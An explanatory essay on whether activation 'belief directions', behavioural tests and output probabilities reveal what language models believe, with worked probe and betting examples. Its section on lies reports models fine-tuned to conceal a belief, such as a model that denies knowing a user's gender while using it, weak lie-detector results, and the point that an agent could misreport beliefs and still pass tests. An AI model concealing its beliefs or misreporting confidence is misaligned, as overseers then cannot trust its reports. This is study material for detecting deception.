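# Belief directions in language models: defining belief so that it can be tested

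## Directions, probes and the claim that they show belief

In research on language models, a belief direction is a line through the space of a model's internal activations. Researchers who use the term treat a statement's position along that line as a measure of how strongly the model holds the statement to be true. Several groups, using different methods, have found that a model's activations differ systematically between true and false statements, and that a very simple classifier can often tell the two apart from the activations alone. Calling this difference a belief is a stronger claim than the finding itself. How much stronger depends on what belief is, which philosophers disagree about. The definition of belief also affects practical questions, such as whether a model that produces a false sentence has lied.

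A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers and transforms that list through a series of computations called layers. A token's list at one layer is called an activation, and in real models it contains thousands of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations inside each layer. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's activation separately. The model uses the last token's activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

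Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "New Orleans" the activation at "New" isn't affected by "Orleans", and information about a whole sentence can come together only at its end. A researcher who wants a single activation for a statement can therefore feed in the statement, pick a layer and record the activation at the last token. The result can depend on the layer.

Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a passage, whether or not the passage is true. Sceptics have concluded that a system which only predicts sequences cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings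 in Language Models*, show one way prediction could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. Telling the two apart lowers the prediction error on such data, and the model learned to separate them linearly. This mechanism is plausible, but it rewards the model for guessing what kind of text it has been given, and such a guess need not be a view about the world.

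### A probe worked by hand

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes only an activation as input, not the text, and returns a label or a number between 0 and 1. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true. Probes and similar tools have worked fairly well for other purposes, such as recovering grammatical features of a sentence, or the state of the board from a model that plays Othello.

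The simplest kind, the difference-of-means probe, can be worked out by hand if activations have only two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher labels statements true or false, records their activations and averages each group. Suppose the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives the direction, (2, 0), and the midpoint between the means is (2, 1). The probe classifies a new statement with the activation (2.5, 4) as true, because only the first number matters along this direction and 2.5 is greater than 2.

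- Subtract the midpoint: (2.5, 4) − (2, 1) = (0.5, 3).
- Project onto the direction, by multiplying entry by entry and adding: 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1.0.
- Squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x): for x = 1.0 this gives 0.73.

Anything above 0.5 falls on the true side, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

The score of 0.73 depends on the length of the direction, which nothing in the model fixes, so it doesn't show that the model is 73% sure. The same activation scores 0.62 if the direction is shortened to (1, 0) and 0.88 if it is lengthened to (4, 0), yet all three probes sort every possible statement in the same way. A researcher can settle the scale by calibration, stretching the direction until 73% of the statements that score 0.73 are true. The score then measures how often such statements are true, and the model could still be quite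 certain of every one of them.

The researcher labeled the statements by whether they were true, and the probe picks up whatever distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. If the true statements were also more familiar sentences, the direction may record familiarity. The new activation also has a value of 4 in a dimension that the probe does not use. That is three units away from both means, which might suggest that the statement is unlike the ones used to build the probe. The output would still be 0.73 if that value were 400, because the probe does not use that dimension.

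A degree of belief must also be tied to what a person would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains the standard treatment through bets. Someone who thinks it three times as likely that a restaurant is open as that it is closed has a degree of belief of 0.75, and should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise. The probe's 0.73 doesn't count as a degree of belief until someone shows that it is similarly tied to what the model would do.

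### What the word "belief" adds

In 2024, Schouten and colleagues studied how a preceding sentence changes a statement's position along such directions, which they called "belief directions". In a later version they called them "truth directions". The main experiment is recognisably the same in both versions: they push the activation of one sentence along the direction and check whether a related sentence moves as well. Whatever the reason for the new name, it leaves the measurements unchanged but considerably limits what a reader may infer from them. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also uses "truth directions" in its account of earlier probing work, and it distinguishes the study of internal representations from the study of what a model outputs.

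A truth direction is any direction along which the activations of true and false statements separate. Calling it a belief direction adds at least one of four further claims, each of which needs different evidence.

A direction that tracks belief should reflect whether the model holds a statement true, rather than whether the researcher does. The model and the researcher agree on most statements in a typical test set. When the model mistakenly holds a false statement true, the direction should put that statement on the true side.

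Another claim is that a statement's position along the direction shows how strongly the model believes it. This requires more than sorting statements correctly, because the model must also hold statements further along the direction more strongly. Even in people, a higher degree of belief doesn't always go with outright belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the holder of a ticket in a fair lottery, who may have a degree of belief of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright, with a lower degree of belief, that their son is at school.

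The word "belief" can also imply that the view is the model's own. Language models continue texts by all sorts of writers, so an activation might encode what the writer or a character believes. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists among its open problems whether a model has a single set of beliefs or expresses those of different agents depending on context.

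The final claim is that the model acts on what the direction encodes. Relying on a statement is different from holding it true, and philosophers give examples of each without the other. A scientist may build years of research on a theory without thinking it literally true. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but not rely on that belief until they have checked. Philosophers call the attitude of relying on a proposition "acceptance" to distinguish it from belief.

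### Three accounts of belief

Which of these claims matter most depends on what makes a state a belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. The debate about models draws mainly on three accounts.

Representationalists hold that a belief is a representation with the right content, stored inside the believer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then tells a daughter. The stored representation helps to cause the remark. The representation must also be available for inference and planning. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria with internal magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacteria away from oxygen-rich water. On Dretske's view, the magnets represent a direction,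 but the bacteria have no beliefs because they lack an integrated set of such systems and cannot learn by association. Truth directions fit most naturally into the representationalist view, but, as with the magnets, an internal quantity can track a feature of the world, and even guide behaviour, without being a belief.

For dispositionalists, believing that it is raining consists in tendencies such as agreeing when someone says so, being surprised at dry pavements and reaching for an umbrella. The Encyclopedia gives the example of an alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about filing deadlines even if nobody knows what is inside his head. By the same reasoning, a model could have beliefs without having a truth direction. The standard objections are that belief and behaviour are only loosely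 linked. A person who likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home. A Muscovite who thinks in 1937 that Stalin's purges are wrong keeps quiet about it, and this is the case that matters most to anyone who worries about deceptive models. More liberal dispositionalists respond by also counting private dispositions, such as what the Muscovite would say in inner speech.

Interpretationists define belief as what best explains behaviour from the outside. In Daniel Dennett's version, the best known, a system believes something if treating it as rational and attributing that belief to it lets an observer capture a pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see. For example, if someone boards up their windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains all three. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would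 have beliefs by this standard. He also accepts, as Donald Davidson did, that two incompatible sets of attributions may fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use an interpretationist definition of belief to ask whether one inferred number can predict a model's answers and decisions.

The accounts differ on whether artificial systems have beliefs. Language agents are systems that use a language model to plan and act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that they have beliefs under every viable interpretationist theory, and under every viable dispositionalist theory that leaves conscious experience out of the relevant dispositions. Under representationalism, whether an artificial system has beliefs depends on its internal states.

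Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief do not require an inner representation of truth, but they look inside the model for a practical reason. Economists elicit people's beliefs by paying them for good forecasts. A model cannot collect the money and may not care about it, but all of its activations can be inspected. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Their practical argument is weaker now than in 2024, when they could write that models did no long-term planning, because there is now more behaviour to study.

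### Lies, errors and successful edits

Lying is commonly defined as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, apply this definition to a model that developers have fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the answer as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting a falsehood. They surveyed seven families of models that others had built to have hidden behaviours, and found limited evidence that these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. When a lie detector does badly on such a model, the detector may have failed or the model may not have been lying.

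To get around this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning, produced before the answer, reveals the hidden belief. One has learned that its user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. This is about the best evidence of a concealed belief currently available, since the same information shapes one answer and is missing from another. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities did poorly on the 13 models. Their median balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the underlying models were instructed to tell. The researchers acknowledge that the method is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something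 is already a form of lie detection, so the test includes only lies that somebody can detect in some setting.

A model can also say something false without lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model can be wrong about a recent event because its training data ended too early, and no detector should flag that as a lie. A prompt meant to induce a lie may also change the belief instead. When they told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity and was very hard to talk out of it. Obedience does not explain this well, because the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and in more theatrical scenarios Gemini almost always dropped the role when simply asked to stop roleplaying. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first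 prompt probably altered what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. Their evidence is entirely behavioural. A dispositionalist could accept it, while a representationalist would want to know whether the model still held some internal record of its real identity.

Model editing, the attempt to change a particular fact in a trained model, raises a similar difficulty. Researchers often describe it as belief revision, but Hase and colleagues observe that in practice an edit replaces one output with another for a given prompt. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), the usual measure counts an edit as successful if the edited model predicts the new answer better than the old one. A model could therefore meet this standard by learning one string of words.

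*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) requires much more. If a model believes the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, it should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and the figure should affect its estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The model should also stand by the figure when challenged, and its activations should resemble those for facts it learned normally. Models given the false fact only in their instructions did well on the practical tasks but often abandoned it in argument. Some models fine-tuned on documents asserting a false fact were harder to classify. One, trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Whether the edit appears successful therefore depends on which of these two tasks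 a researcher scores.

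## Belief defined by what it predicts about behaviour

If belief is a matter of how a system behaves, researchers can test for it without looking at activations at all. The simplest behavioural definition is that a model believes a statement if it asserts the statement whenever someone asks. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, sets a higher standard. Schwitzgebel's full account of belief includes conscious experiences, such as feelings of surprise, and nobody knows whether models have any. To set that question aside, Schwitzgebel defines a substitute, "belief*", which depends only on behaviour and on cognitive tendencies that behaviour can define. A model believes* a statement P if:

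- it reliably outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often outputs P when P bears on another question, for example when P supports an answer to a question about Q;
- it rarely denies P, professes ignorance of P, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later;
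- these tendencies stay fairly stable until evidence against P turns up.

As with Rudolfo the alien, the model's internals do not matter, but the conditions are still hard to meet. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then in the same reply counted along the row and arrived at cobalt. That model is long out of date, but the example shows how a system can output a correct statement without believing* it.

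Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, adopt only the condition about direct questions and add a check on logic. Their test items come in threes, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepts the first two scores 1 if it also accepts the conclusion and 0 if it rejects it. Claude-instant-1.2 was the most accurate and most coherent of the models they tested, but they found no clear trend across models. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering gives only a narrow view of belief. Their coherence score is also flawed, because a program that answered yes to everything would get full marks. A better test would use questions to which the same belief requires different answers.

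### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists look for this kind of variety. Smolin and Wilder take their definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The definition treats beliefs and desires together because neither predicts much alone. For example, a doctor who orders a test may think the disease is likely, or may think it is unlikely but would be terrible to miss. Smolin and Wilder therefore state the costs and payoffs in many of their prompts, so that they mostly have only the belief left to infer.

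The study ran nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads what one player has seen in a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third, it judges which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

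The model answered 16 separate prompts for every case. In three, it rated how likely the event was, once as a number, once on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing among five ranges. In one, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, it made a decision under a stated rule, which was a probability threshold, a pair of error costs or a bet.

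Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number per case, z, could account for all 16 answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision j, their equation is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model says yes, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. In words, the log odds of a yes rise in a straight line with the log odds of the belief. The slope βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief can never make a yes less likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and this tipping point acts as its decision threshold.

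Suppose the tipping point is 0.2 and the slope is 2. The model answers yes half the time when z = 0.2, about 88% of the time when z = 0.4, and about 16% of the time when z = 0.1. With a slope of 10, it would answer yes to almost every case at 0.4 and no to almost every case at 0.1. A model with a steep slope therefore acts on a sharp threshold, while the decisions of a model with a shallow slope are only loosely related to its belief.

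The probability that the model states follows a different equation, a Beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ. Its average is z, and φ sets how tightly the stated probabilities cluster around it. This puts z on the probability scale, whereas a probe's score must be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the 16 answers are independent once z is fixed, so z must account for any agreement among them.

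The restrictions matter more than the details of the curves. If a number could relate to answers in any way, each possible pattern of answers could be assigned its own value, and one number would "explain" even random behaviour. Requiring each decision to rise steadily with z rules this out. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a version with two hidden numbers per case, but neither predicted detectably better.

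They fitted the equations on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. Their main measure, the concordance index, is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. The comparison includes only cases where all 16 answers were in a readable format, which left just 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

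A harder version of the test fitted the equations without any cases from one way of phrasing the decision, one domain, or both. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the withheld cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60–80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy. This is the study's most impressive result, because learning the quirks of particular prompts would not have been enough to make these predictions.

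A capable model's stated probability captures most of the predictive information in z. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions that used only the stated probability with predictions that used every answer except the one being predicted, and measured how far each exceeded chance. If chance is a concordance of 0.50, all the other answers give 0.90, and the stated probability gives 0.86, then the stated probability recovers 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, of the improvement over chance. For the best models, the actual share was over 90%. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably worse guide to z, and z itself was less closely related to their decisions.

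### When a bet contradicts a stated probability

One of the prompts offers a bet that wins r points if the event is true and loses 1 point otherwise. For a model with a degree of belief p, the expected gain is

p × r − (1 − p) × 1

The expected gain is positive when p is greater than 1 / (r + 1). At odds of 2 to 1, r is 2 and the threshold is one third. If a model gives the event a 60% chance, its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points, so it should accept the bet. If it refuses, either its answers are inconsistent or it is risk-averse.

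We can't distinguish the two from a single refusal, but we can from several bets. Suppose a model weighs each point lost four times as heavily as each point won. Its threshold becomes 4 / (r + 4), which is higher at all odds but still falls as the odds improve.

| Points won (r) for 1 point risked | Threshold if only the expected gain matters | Threshold if losses count four times as much |
|---|---|---|
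| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 30.8% |
| 19 | 5% | 17.4% |

A model with this attitude to losses would predictably refuse the 2 to 1 bet on a 60% chance and accept the same bet at 4 to 1. But no fixed attitude to risk would explain a model that accepted 2 to 1 on events it rated at 40% and refused the same odds on events it rated at 60%.

Smolin and Wilder used the four values of r in the table and also worded each decision as a probability threshold, such as "act if the probability is at least 33.3%", and as a ratio of costs, such as "a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm". All three wordings call for the same action from a model that maximises expected points. The fitted tipping points of GPT-5.6 Terra were the closest to the instructed values. Weaker models' tipping points varied with the wording, and these models often required a higher degree of belief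 before they would accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this higher requirement and take no position on whether it is irrational. But risk aversion is a weak justification when the prompt states a probability threshold, because the threshold leaves nothing for the model's own preferences to decide.

They do not entirely settle whether the weaker models count as believers. When they discuss tipping points, they suggest that even these models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, which the models do not reliably convert into probabilities. In their conclusion, they write that early models are not necessarily worth viewing as believers. Both positions are defensible because the definition requires actions to be predicted "sufficiently well", and nobody has specified how well that is.

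### Does the model hold the belief, or one running instance?

A model is a fixed set of weights, but every conversation runs those weights on a different text. Wilder, writing separately about the same project, asks whether the believer is the base model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with a whole conversation in its context. The question matters more when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because that reasoning involves random sampling and the same model can reason differently about the same patient each time.

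Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning that precedes it, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, none of which had to end in a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 25 probabilities per case. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was between answers that followed different pieces of reasoning, rather than among answers that followed the same piece.

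The answers an instance gave after its reasoning usually still helped to predict the decisions of other instances, though answers that followed the same reasoning as a decision generally predicted it better. It therefore makes sense to attribute a belief to the model when its instances agree, and to a single instance when its reasoning has led it to a different view. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, goes further and attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity bound to one conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model.

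Earlier text can also change an instance's answers without giving it evidence. When Ward and colleagues put a long series of untruthful answers into the context, GPT-4's own answers became less truthful, while those of two weaker models did not. On a strict reading of Schwitzgebel's stability condition, this would count against GPT-4, since nothing in the context was a reason to change its mind.

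At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the activations are the same in all 25 runs. A belief-direction probe that reads them there must return the same score every time, so it cannot detect any belief that an instance forms later. To study those beliefs, researchers would also have to record activations after the reasoning.

### Stated beliefs and actual decisions

Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from many answers at once. In practice, people usually ask the model how sure it is, but the number it gives may not be related to what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs no assumptions about the model's preferences. They ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then compare both with the truth.

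The main requirement is that the stated probability should contain all the model's information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 turn out to have it, compared with 10 of the other 60, the diagnoses reflected information that the stated 30% left out. Formally, the requirement is a ⊥ θ | p, meaning that once the stated probability p is known, the action a (here, the diagnosis) should give no further information about the true state θ (whether the patient has the disease).

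Yamin and colleagues also require that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. They prove that data meeting both requirements could have come from an agent that holds the stated belief and acts on it rationally, apart from some randomness.

They applied the test to four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, using GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information about the diagnosis beyond the stated probability. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, but only by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The results on guiding action were better. Choices clearly moved the right way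 in nine combinations, and moved the wrong way only for Llama on fever. The results for the other six were consistent with little or no movement.

Yamin and colleagues describe passing both requirements of this test as closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving it. A sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. The requirement about information is not enough on its own, because an agent that picked its actions at random and reported random probabilities would meet it.

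*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap between confidence and action. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its confidence and then placed bets at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance, for example, should bet against it if the market puts it at 90%. In a warm-up with a fair coin, six of the seven models picked the right side every time. On the real questions, no model bet in the direction its own confidence implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet in the opposite direction more than half the time.

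The models saw the market price when they bet but not when they gave their confidence, and a sensible forecaster might move towards the price. That would justify a smaller bet, but not one on the opposite side. The directions of the bets were also quite stable, with a correlation of around 90% between two different goals. So the models bet in a consistent way that their reported confidence did not explain.

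Pal and colleagues found milder failures in two other tests. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that reliably gave correct answers, but were told to use it only when unsure. Models generally searched more when they were less confident, but for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o defended its confident answers and gave up its doubtful ones more consistently than most models, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than small open models.

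Across the experiments, better calibration was only weakly associated with consistent action, with an average correlation of 0.17. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between confidence and action when models may decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 90% when c is 9. The models kept answering when penalties were high, and scored far lower than they would have by following their own stated confidence.

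Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are partly true. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence that guides all its decisions. Their data give some support to the first explanation, because confidence measured by sampling many answers matched behaviour better than stated confidence did, although the two were about equally well calibrated.

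Smolin and Wilder's results are more favourable partly because they used newer models and partly because their main test is more forgiving. That test lets the threshold for acting differ between prompts, so a model that is always too cautious about bets can still score well. Pal and colleagues instead compare each bet with the bet that would be optimal given the model's confidence. On the evidence so far, a strong recent model's stated probability is usually a good guide to how the model will rank its options, but researchers should check whether it acts at the exact threshold that the probability implies.

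### A classifier that would pass

An obvious objection to the behavioural tests is that an ordinary statistical classifier could pass them. Such a classifier might read a patient's profile and output the probability of kidney disease. A few added lines of code could print this probability on request, recommend screening when it exceeds a threshold, and accept a bet when it exceeds 1 / (r + 1). The program's decisions would never change from yes to no as the probability rose, and they would contain no information that the probability lacks. It would pass Smolin and Wilder's main test and Yamin and colleagues' test more cleanly than any language model, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient.

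Wilder accepts that some systems are perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so the prediction has to rely on a standard of rationality, such as what an agent ought to do given its information and goals. This excludes a falling rock but not the classifier, which meets the standard perfectly within its small domain.

A more effective reply is that the classifier's abilities are narrow. It cannot follow a game of Werewolf, apply a decision rule that its programmer did not anticipate, or use the information that a patient has kidney disease when someone asks about a drug that can harm the kidneys. It therefore fails the conditions in Schwitzgebel's definition for inference and use in other contexts. On this reply, the best evidence for belief in language models is successful predictions in new domains and with new wordings, rather than high scores on familiar prompts. The reply also makes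 belief a matter of degree, so the classifier may have beliefs in a very limited sense, which an interpretationist who already grants beliefs to a chess machine can accept.

The interpretationist can also ask whether attributing beliefs to a system helps predict what it does. For the classifier, a short formula predicts everything, and calling its output a belief adds nothing. No comparably short formula exists for a large language model. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make a comparison of this kind in discussing new names that models introduce. The training text never used these names for the things in question, so their reference cannot simply come from that text. They argue that the hypothesis that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions explains such cases more simply than the hypothesis that it only passes on what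 people wrote.

These replies justify describing models as believers in order to predict their behaviour. They won't satisfy anyone who thinks belief also requires the right internal states, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe. Their experiments also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are a small part of what a believer does and the part a classifier can most easily imitate.

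### Where this leaves the search for directions

A number can predict a model's answers without existing as a quantity inside the model. The model might compute something like z once, store it along a direction and use it for every decision. Or it might work out each answer separately from the patient's profile, with compatible results because the same training shaped them all. Smolin and Wilder did not examine activations and take no position on whether a belief needs a particular internal form. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act.

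A model's answers and actions can differ from what its activations encode. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models play matrix games, a version of poker and a game of hidden identities. They trained linear probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the activations, and also asked the models for the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. In most of the follow-up checks, a similar predictor that saw only the raw game information did much worse, so the probes were reading something the model had worked out. Yet the models often failed to act on this information. Playing optimally on what the probes decoded would have improved their payoffs in about 95% of games.

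A representationalist might say that these models have accurate beliefs that they fail to express or act on. For a behaviourist, information that affects neither answers nor actions isn't belief, even if a probe can easily read it. Sobotka and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "belief" in a game theorist's sense, to mean the most accurate information that a linear probe can recover, and they warn that this need not match what philosophers mean. A more accurate probe always gets closer to the belief under their definition, but it may get further away under a behavioural one, because a model that is wrong about an opponent's card should have a wrong belief about it.

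Behaviour can nevertheless provide a better target for a probe than the truth. A researcher could infer z for a set of patients and select those for whom it is clearly mistaken, such as healthy patients whom the model consistently treats as ill. These cases would help distinguish a belief direction, which should agree with z, from a direction that follows the facts. The comparison could mislead in one case, where the model answers every prompt as if it held a belief that it does not hold. Its z would then describe the pretence, and a direction that disagreed with z might be a more accurate guide to what the model believes.

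## Why the probability of an output is not a degree of belief

If a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is", the 0.95 estimates how likely the token "Paris" is to come next in a text. This differs from being 95% sure that Paris is the capital, because a degree of belief attaches to a proposition, which an English sentence and its Spanish translation can both express. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that inferring degrees of belief from output probabilities requires a bridge principle, a rule linking the two. They examine three such principles and reject them all.

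### The probability of a whole sentence

The crudest rule would equate belief in a sentence with the probability of the sentence itself. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(sentence) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the ten tokens in a true sentence, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, however sure the model is that it is true. Each extra token lowers the probability further. If this probability were the model's degree of belief, the model would believe almost nothing, and it would believe long sentences least.

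Suppose the same model gives the negated sentence a probability of 0.0002. The two probabilities add up to 0.0012, but degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. Nearly all the remaining probability is spread over unrelated sentences that could have appeared in the same place.

Dividing by the sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the first becomes 0.001 / 0.0012, or about 0.83. But the result then depends on how often people write the sentence rather than its denial, and people rarely deny what nobody has suggested. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that negation reversed the correlation between probability and truth in LLaMA-2-70B, a model from Meta. They tested simple statements about which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. A statement's log probability correlated with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95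 for Spanish words, but at −0.63 and −0.89 once "not" was inserted. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France. A measure of belief based on sentence probability would therefore tend to be right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones.

### From "Yes" to every way of agreeing

Asking a question avoids the problem of length. Under what Keeling and Street call the Simple Bridge Principle, a model's degree of belief that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is the probability of "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" But the model could also agree with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", which divides the probability among them. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes the general problem, known as surface form competition, in which variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" divide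 the probability of a single answer.

The invented numbers below show how a model might reply to two different questions.

| Start of the reply | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| True | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.15 | 0 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Probably | 0.10 | 0 |
| Something irrelevant | 0.10 | 0 |

The model is fifteen times as likely to agree with A as to disagree with it, and it is almost evenly split on B. Yet the simple principle gives 0.40 for A and 0.55 for B, which would mean that the model believes B more strongly.

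The Additive Bridge Principle counts every affirmative reply and gives 0.75 for A. This puts the two questions in the right order, but agreement and disagreement on A total only 0.80 because some of the probability goes to other replies, including irrelevant ones such as Keeling and Street's examples, "triangle" and "Basingstoke". The error can be large. A model trained to avoid a topic might give 0.90 to a polite refusal, 0.09 to agreement and 0.01 to disagreement. The additive principle would set its degree of belief at 0.09, which would normally indicate strong disbelief, even though the model is nine times as likely to agree as to disagree.

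Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, correct for this by ignoring every reply that neither agrees nor disagrees. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to "Is it the case that p?", including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(p). The matching total for dissent is ds(p). The model's degree of belief, or credence, is then

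cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

For question A this gives 0.75 / 0.80, or about 0.94, and for the model that avoids the topic it gives 0.90. Hofweber and colleagues offer a practical approximation that counts only "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.40 / 0.45 for A, or about 0.89.

This is the best of the four definitions. It needs no labelled statements, and it applies to any proposition that fits into the question. It also allows a model to be incoherent. The shares of assent and dissent for one question must add up to 1, but p and its negation are separate questions, so a model could score 0.9 on both. Hofweber and colleagues would see that as a failure of the model's rationality rather than a flaw in their definition.

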